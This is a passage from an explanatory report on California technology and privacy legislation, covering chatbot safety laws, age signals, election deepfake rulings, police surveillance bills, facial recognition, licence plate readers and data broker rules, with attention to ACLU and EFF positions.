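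EFF also objected that volunteers who maintain free, open-source operating systems, which anyone may copy and change, have no easy way to run an age-signal service. Wicks amended the bill to exempt operating systems distributed under open-source licences before the Assembly passed it by 68 votes to 1 in May. EFF welcomed the change but thought it unclear what would happen when a company built such a system into a commercial product.

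The Senate removed the expansion to browsers and websites in July, and EFF withdrew its opposition. The Assembly later accepted the Senate's amendments 69 to 0, according to LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026).

Newsom then signed AB 1709 (2026), which gives age signals a much larger role. It requires social media companies to exclude users under 16 unless the companies turn off "addictive" features for them, such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. The legislators who wrote it consider it necessary because of a mental health crisis among teenagers. EFF urged a veto, arguing that the definition of addictive features is so broad that the law amounts to a social media ban for anyone under 16 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Liu and Alajaji (2026) repeated the criticism for EFF after the signing, in *Governor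 Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*. Once AB 1043 is in force, social media apps will receive a signal when a user is under 16 and will have to act on it.

### Chatbots: SB 243 and AB 1064

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations. California began regulating these systems after reports that teenagers had harmed themselves. One was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of talking with a chatbot based on a television character.

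The legislature passed two chatbot bills in 2025. One of them, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla, requires a chatbot's operator to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Injured people can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

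Padilla's bill was stricter in July, when it had two provisions that the final law lacks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes that version as requiring independent audits and banning unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, such as unsolicited "I miss you" messages.

TechNet, an industry group, led a coalition that argued the definition would cover general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which it thought were far less likely to mislead anyone. The committee replied that people also form intense attachments to those systems. TechNet wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law, because companies could otherwise be sued over a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice. It also warned that duties to minors would force companies to verify ages, which it called "privacy intrusive". The final law's extra protections apply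 only to users the operator *knows* are minors, so a company can comply without checking ages. From 2027, AB 1043's age signals will give many operators that knowledge.

AB 1064, by Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1018, would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. In its *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, the privacy group EPIC described the bill's limits as more substantial than SB 243's.

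Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors, who needed to learn to use AI safely. His concern about the wording was reasonable, because a general-purpose chatbot can produce such a wide range of text that few companies could be confident that none of the listed conduct was foreseeable.

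The committee's July 2025 list for SB 243 includes no ACLU organisation. EFF warned in its letter to legislative leaders that both bills contained unconstitutional provisions that courts would block.

### SB 1119 and AB 2023

In his veto message Newsom offered to work on another chatbot bill in 2026. The result was a pair of bills with a shared framework: SB 1119, by Padilla, and AB 2023, by Wicks. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the version of April 2026. Unlike AB 1064, it would have let children use companion chatbots under certain conditions:

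- Operators would assess the risks to children each year, reduce them and submit to independent audits.
- A chatbot could not encourage self-harm, claim to be conscious, flatter a child excessively or advertise products in conversation.
- By default, it would send no notifications at night or during school hours and keep no record of a conversation for more than 48 hours. Only a parent could change these settings.
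- If a child seemed to be at substantial risk, the operator would have 12 hours to alert a parent whose account was linked to the child's.

The bill let operators either use AB 1043's age signals or give all users nearly all of the protections meant for children, so companies did not have to guess who was a child. The second option preserves anonymity, but adults would be using a children's product with settings that only a parent could change, so most operators would probably choose the signals.

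This is close to the choice that the district judge rejected in the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. SB 1119 has a better chance in court because the signal already exists and reveals only an age bracket. The committee also found the bill's notices and advertising limits clear and narrow. However, under AB 1043, operating systems and app stores send signals to app developers, and AB 1856 no longer extends the system to websites. If a teenager uses a chatbot only in a browser, its operator may never receive a signal.

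The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy supported the bills partly on privacy grounds. It argued that children tell chatbots intimate details that companies can use for advertising, and that parents cannot keep up with every new control. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed SB 1119 in April. The committee did not mention any ACLU organisation in its summary of the two sides. The parental alert is the part most likely to trouble a civil-liberties group, because a teenager may have good reason to hide from a parent what they tell a chatbot.

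Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, the same day as AB 1709. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher reports that it limits the time minors can spend with chatbots, requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm and allows companies to be held liable if they fail to act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

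### Election deepfakes: AB 2655 and AB 2839

Laws against election deepfakes restrict speech more directly than age checks do, because they single out particular messages. In September 2024, weeks before the presidential election, Newsom signed two of them.

AB 2655 required large online platforms to block some deceptive AI-made or altered election content in the period around an election, and to label other such content. AB 2839 prohibited people from maliciously distributing such content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment, and allowed lawsuits against those who did. It permitted parody only if it was labeled.

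Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with an AI imitation of her voice, sued to block both laws. The social media company X also challenged AB 2655. John Mendez, a federal district judge in Sacramento, struck down both laws in August 2025.

Mendez rejected AB 2655 because it required websites to block users' posts. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents states from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. AB 2839 punished people for their own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover, so Mendez reviewed that law under the First Amendment. He applied strict scrutiny and found that it restricted far more speech than it needed to, partly because of its label requirement for parody. When he first blocked most of the law in October 2024, he noted that a label of the required size would have covered the whole frame of Kohls's video.

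## Bills on police surveillance and personal data

The ACLU's positions on police surveillance bills are easier to find than its positions on chatbots or automated decisions. The affiliates and ACLU California Action sponsored some of these bills and led the opposition to others. They often began by gathering their own evidence, either by requesting police records or by testing a product.

### CalECPA: a warrant for electronic data

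The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, or CalECPA (SB 178), requires state and local agencies to get a warrant before searching someone's phone or demanding their electronic information from a company. The ACLU of Northern California sponsored it with EFF and the California Newspaper Publishers Association. Governor Brown signed it on October 8, 2015.

Police need a warrant to obtain a suspect's messages, location or records of who contacted whom. The warrant must specify the period and the person or account it covers. Police do not need one for basic subscriber information, such as a name and phone number. If someone's life or physical safety is in danger, they can get the data without a warrant, but within three days they must justify the emergency to a judge or apply for a warrant. If the judge is not persuaded, the police must destroy what they obtained.

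The police must also notify the person they investigated, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA)*. A defendant can ask the court to exclude evidence that police gathered in violation of the law and to order its destruction. Exclusion gives police a strong reason to comply, because evidence from an illegal search may be useless at trial. The exclusion rule also made the bill harder to pass. The state constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature to exclude relevant evidence from criminal cases, according to the bill digest on Plural Policy.

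The Senate first passed CalECPA 39 to 0, although some police groups opposed it, according to SC Magazine's *Calif. Senate approves bill requiring warrant before electronic device search*. Supporters included Apple, Google, Facebook, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the San Diego Police Officers Association. The Chamber and TechNet usually oppose privacy bills that impose duties on business, but this one restricted the government and gave companies a clear ground for refusing its demands.

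### Geofeedia

CalECPA did little to limit police searches of public posts. Privacy International's *Social media sites push back against police* notes that police need no warrant to search public data. By 2016, several companies were selling software that did the searching for them.

The ACLU of California asked 63 California law enforcement agencies for records about social media monitoring software. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 52 had replied by October 2016, and that 21 of those used such tools and 13 had used one called Geofeedia. Geofeedia claimed 500 law enforcement and public safety clients. Its representative told police in an email that a product feature had "covered Ferguson/Mike Brown nationally with great success", a reference to the protests after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri.

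The emails also revealed where Geofeedia got its data. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, described three arrangements:

- Instagram supplied a stream of public posts, including any locations that users had attached.
- Facebook supplied a ranked feed of public posts on a chosen topic, such as a hashtag, event or place.
- Twitter, through a subsidiary, let Geofeedia search its database of public tweets.

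Instagram and Facebook cut off this access on September 19, 2016, after the ACLU told them what it had found. Twitter sent Geofeedia a cease-and-desist letter but kept supplying data. It suspended Geofeedia's commercial access on October 11, the day the ACLU published its findings, according to Engadget's *ACLU* (2016).

The ACLU had changed police surveillance across the country without a new law, but the change depended on the companies' policies. Twitter already banned the use of its data for surveillance, yet Geofeedia was still advertising its product that July as a way to monitor protesters. The ACLU therefore asked all three companies to audit developers as well as publish rules for them.

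### Local surveillance ordinances

Most of the agencies had acquired these tools with little public debate. Local surveillance ordinances require that debate before a purchase. Typically, the police department must publish a policy on what the tool is for, who may use it and how long the data will be kept, and must assess the costs and the effects on civil liberties. The city council or county board then votes at a public meeting, and the department reports each year on how it used the tool.

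Santa Clara County adopted California's first such ordinance in 2016. Berkeley, Davis, Oakland and Palo Alto followed in 2018, San Francisco in 2019 and San Diego in 2022. San Francisco's ordinance also banned city departments from using facial recognition.

The ACLU of California supported SB 1186 (2018), which would have extended public review to communities statewide. The ACLU of Northern California's *California Assembly Privacy Committee Approves Legislation Requiring Community Oversight* described the bill as a way to keep federal immigration authorities from exploiting local police databases. The bill did not become law.

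These ordinances require elected officials to decide in public whether to allow surveillance technology, but the officials can still approve it. San Diego, for example, has such an ordinance and at least 500 licence plate cameras.

### The facial recognition test and AB 1215

In 2019, shortly before California legislators voted on facial recognition software, the ACLU used Amazon's version, Rekognition, to compare photographs of all 120 legislators with 25,000 public arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 26 of them, about one in five, to people in the arrest photos. An independent expert from the University of California, Berkeley, verified the results, according to the ACLU of Northern California.

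Amazon accused the ACLU of "knowingly misusing and misrepresenting" its facial recognition software. The ACLU had used the default setting, which reports a match at 80 percent confidence, while Amazon recommended at least 99 percent for police. Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019) reports both sides of the dispute.

Amazon's objection limits what the test can prove. A 99 percent threshold would have produced fewer false matches, and the test does not show how many would have remained. But a police department could have made the same mistake by leaving the default threshold unchanged. The test involved three million comparisons, so 26 false matches amount to about one error in 115,000. Even at that rate, a body camera that compared every passing face with thousands of photos could produce false matches regularly.

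More than half of the wrongly matched legislators were people of colour. This is weak evidence of racial bias because there were so few errors and no comparison with the proportion of all legislators who were people of colour, but the ACLU also cited larger studies that had found such bias.

Assembly Member Phil Ting, a San Francisco Democrat, was one of the 26. His bill, AB 1215, barred police from using facial recognition or any other biometric surveillance with body cameras or their footage. KERO's *California bill looks to ban facial recognition software from police body cameras* reported that law enforcement groups, including the California State Sheriffs' Association, opposed it. The Senate made the ban temporary, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019). The Express Tribune's *California legislature bars facial recognition for police body cameras* (2019) reported that the Assembly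 approved the three-year version 42 to 18. Newsom signed the bill.

The ban took little away from police at the time. Axon, a leading maker of body cameras, had already said it would not add facial recognition, and Microsoft had refused to supply it to a California agency for that purpose. However, either company could reverse its decision.

SB 1038 (2022) would have made the ban permanent, as Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning … and keeps turning* reported, but it failed and the ban expired in January 2023. ACLU California Action then sponsored AB 1034, by Assembly Member Lori Wilson, to ban the practice for another three years. The proposed ban died when legislators replaced the bill's text, a manoeuvre known as "gut and amend", according to ACLU California Action's *The Freedom from Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* (2024).

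### Why the ACLU opposed AB 1814

Ting, the ACLU's ally in 2019, took a different approach in 2024 with AB 1814, which would have let police use facial recognition but barred arrests based on a match alone. The ACLU led more than 70 groups in opposing the bill.

The ACLU of Northern California argued that police could easily find a second reason for an arrest. They might put the matched person's photo in a line-up and ask a witness to choose. But the software picks people because they look like the suspect, so the witness may make the same mistake. The ACLU said that almost all known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition had happened in places that already had this rule. That is good evidence that the rule does not prevent wrongful arrests, though it does not show how many more there would have been without it.

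The bill would also have let police build search databases from driver's licence photos, and it lacked sanctions like those in CalECPA. EFF objected that it had "neither a suppression remedy nor a usable private cause of action", according to Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading*.

Better sanctions would probably not have won the ACLU's support. It opposes police facial recognition even if the software makes no mistakes, because the government could then identify everyone at a protest or a clinic with no effort.

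Supporters of facial recognition see a match as a lead for a person to check. Amazon said the technology could help identify criminals, find missing children and combat human trafficking. With no ban in force, police could continue using it without the limits in AB 1814. The ACLU accepted that risk because it thought approval from the legislature would lead many more departments to adopt the technology, which it described as in a "legal grey area".

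AB 1814 died in the Senate Appropriations Committee in August 2024. The ACLU counted it as the third such bill to fail in five years and concluded that Californians did not support any law sanctioning government use of facial recognition. San Francisco voters' approval of Proposition E in March 2024 is evidence against that conclusion. Biometric Update's *Voters likely pass facial recognition freedoms for police in San Francisco* said the measure would significantly deregulate police use of the technology. In 2026 ACLU California Action still held that "a total prohibition" was the only responsible standard for police.

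### Licence plate readers and SB 34

An automated licence plate reader photographs every passing car. Software reads the plate and checks it against a "hot list" of wanted vehicles. The system also stores plates that don't match, with the time and place, so police can later look up where a car has been.

SB 34 (2015) requires agencies that run or search automated license plate reader systems to secure the data and publish a policy stating who may use it, for what purposes, and how long they keep it. Public agencies may share the data only with other public agencies. The state attorney general and the ACLU interpret this as a ban on sharing with federal or out-of-state agencies. SB 34 doesn't limit how long agencies may keep the data, but a separate law generally limits the California Highway Patrol to 60 days.

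A state audit in 2020 found poor compliance at all four agencies it examined. The Los Angeles Police Department had no policy on licence plate cameras. It had stored 320 million images, of which only 400,000 had matched a hot list when the camera took them. One agency had approved sharing with more than a thousand organisations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1013* (2026).

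In 2023 civil liberties groups reported that 71 California agencies had broken the law on sharing such data. CalMatters later found more than 100 violations in one month of 2025, including searches that Los Angeles police and the San Diego and Orange County sheriffs ran for federal immigration agencies. In Texas, an officer looking for a woman searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff there said her family had feared for her safety.

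Even after a successful lawsuit, the ACLU and EFF have had trouble stopping the Marin County sheriff from sharing drivers' locations with federal and out-of-state agencies. They sued in 2021, and the sheriff agreed to stop in a 2022 settlement. In October 2026 the Point Reyes Light, a local newspaper, reported, citing audit logs, that the office had shared data with such agencies again in late 2024, 254,131 times in November alone. The ACLU and EFF demanded an explanation and filed a public records request for proof that the sharing had stopped, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Marin County Sheriff's Office Shared Automated License Plate Reader Information*.

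Other cases could decide whether SB 34 and the constitution offer much protection at all:

- **Sharing.** The attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for giving data to agencies in more than two dozen states. The case was still in court a year later, as Coffey (2026), in *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*, reported.
- **The right to sue.** In *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*, a state appeals court held that people suing under SB 34 must show "actual harm". Two ACLU foundations and EFF asked the California Supreme Court to review the ruling. They argued that mass collection is itself the harm the law was meant to prevent, according to King (2026), in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*.
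- **Warrants.** The ACLU of Northern California and EFF sued San Jose over warrantless searches of data from nearly 500 cameras. A judge dismissed the case in October 2026, ruling that drivers had no reasonable expectation of privacy, according to *Judge Upholds Calif. City's Use of Police License Plate Reader Data* (2026). The groups will appeal. They say the judge ignored Supreme Court rulings on how much a person's combined movements reveal (Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*).
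- **The cameras themselves.** The ACLU Foundation of San Diego & Imperial Counties sued San Diego on September 29, 2026, a date given in KESQ's *San Diego, SDPD sued over automated license plate readers* (2026). It wants the city to remove its plate readers and delete the data, as PANA's *ACLU asks court to compel San Diego to do away with Flock* (2026) describes.

### Two failed bills on licence plate data

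Senator Sabrina Cervantes tried to tighten SB 34 with SB 274 (2025). The bill would have required audits and limited storage of plates not on a hot list to 60 days. It passed the Assembly with exactly the 41 votes it needed.

Newsom vetoed the license plate reader bill. He wrote that police investigating an old case may not know within 60 days that they need the data, and that limits on sharing could slow the pursuit of a highway shooter across county lines. He also objected to the cost of audits and said the bill would prevent searches for missing people. The same week, CalMatters reported that Riverside County deputies had tracked cars without recording why, according to Route Fifty's *Newsom just vetoed a bill to regulate license plate readers* (2025).

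Cervantes's next bill, SB 1013 (2026), allowed searches for missing people and made the audits depend on funding. It also required a case number for nearly every search and cut the storage limit to 30 days. Nearly 40 police agencies and unions opposed it. They said old data helps investigators find patterns and check witnesses' accounts, and that the cameras alert officers to wanted vehicles in time to act. In *‘Don’t Flock me’*, Sabalow (2026) credits the cameras with helping to catch suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers in the previous year.

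The Assembly committee noted that opponents had supplied no figures on how many cases police had solved with old data about people not suspected of anything. Successful searches in recent cases are little evidence of the value of keeping records of everyone's movements for years. A Los Angeles police audit in July 2026 found that cameras from the company Flock were wrong about a third of the vehicles they identified as stolen.

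Legislators later weakened the bill to let police archive data after 60 days instead of deleting it, though police would have needed a warrant to search the archived data, with some exceptions. The sheriffs still opposed it. On August 31, 2026, the session's last day, Assembly majority leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry stopped the bill before a floor vote, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). Such legislation had now failed five years in a row.

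No ACLU organisation is on the final list of supporters and opponents in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 274* (2025), or on the Assembly committee's July 2026 list for SB 1013. The SB 274 analysis lists EFF as an opponent, alongside the police groups, but does not give EFF's reasons. The San Diego lawsuit suggests that a storage limit alone would not satisfy the ACLU affiliate there. According to the suit, even a month of data, which is what San Diego keeps, lets police work out people's habits and associations.

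### Proposition 24 and the Delete Act

The ACLU of California also opposed Proposition 24 (2020), which expanded the state's consumer privacy act and created the privacy agency. It objected that people would still have to tell each company not to sell their data, and said companies should have to ask first. It also argued that the measure allowed "pay for privacy", in which a business charges customers more if they refuse to share their data, and that this would be hardest on people who could least afford it.

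Common Sense Media and Consumer Watchdog supported the measure, which the property developer Alastair Mactaggart financed. They valued the new agency, the new limits on the use of sensitive information, and a rule that made it hard for legislators to weaken the law later. EFF took neither side. About 56 percent of voters approved it.

The agency has since given its supporters some of what they wanted, including the rules on automated decisions. But opting out of data sales remained tedious. In 2024 Newsom vetoed AB 3048, which would have required browsers to offer a setting that tells every website not to sell the user's data (EFF, 2024). He signed a similar bill, AB 566, the next year.

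The Delete Act (SB 362, 2023) makes it easier for Californians to delete personal data held by data brokers, which sell information about people who have never dealt with them directly. Without the law, a resident would have to find and contact hundreds of companies. Brokers must now register with the privacy agency, which opened a single deletion website in January 2026. Residents prove that they live in California, enter details such as their email address and phone number, and submit one request that goes to every registered broker.

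Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to check the system at least every 45 days, delete the data of anyone they can match, and keep deleting new data about that person. A broker that ignores a request faces a fine of $200 a day. Independent audits begin in 2028. The law exempts some data that federal privacy laws cover, such as credit reports, and it does not affect data a company collected from its own customers.

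EFF helped defeat SB 1076 (2024), which it said would have created loopholes for data brokers. In 2026 the legislature passed AB 883, which shortens the 45-day periods to 30 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). It also passed AB 1542, which bars businesses from selling sensitive information, including a person's precise location, unless that person intentionally directs them to disclose it. For sensitive information, this is close to the rule the ACLU wanted in 2020.
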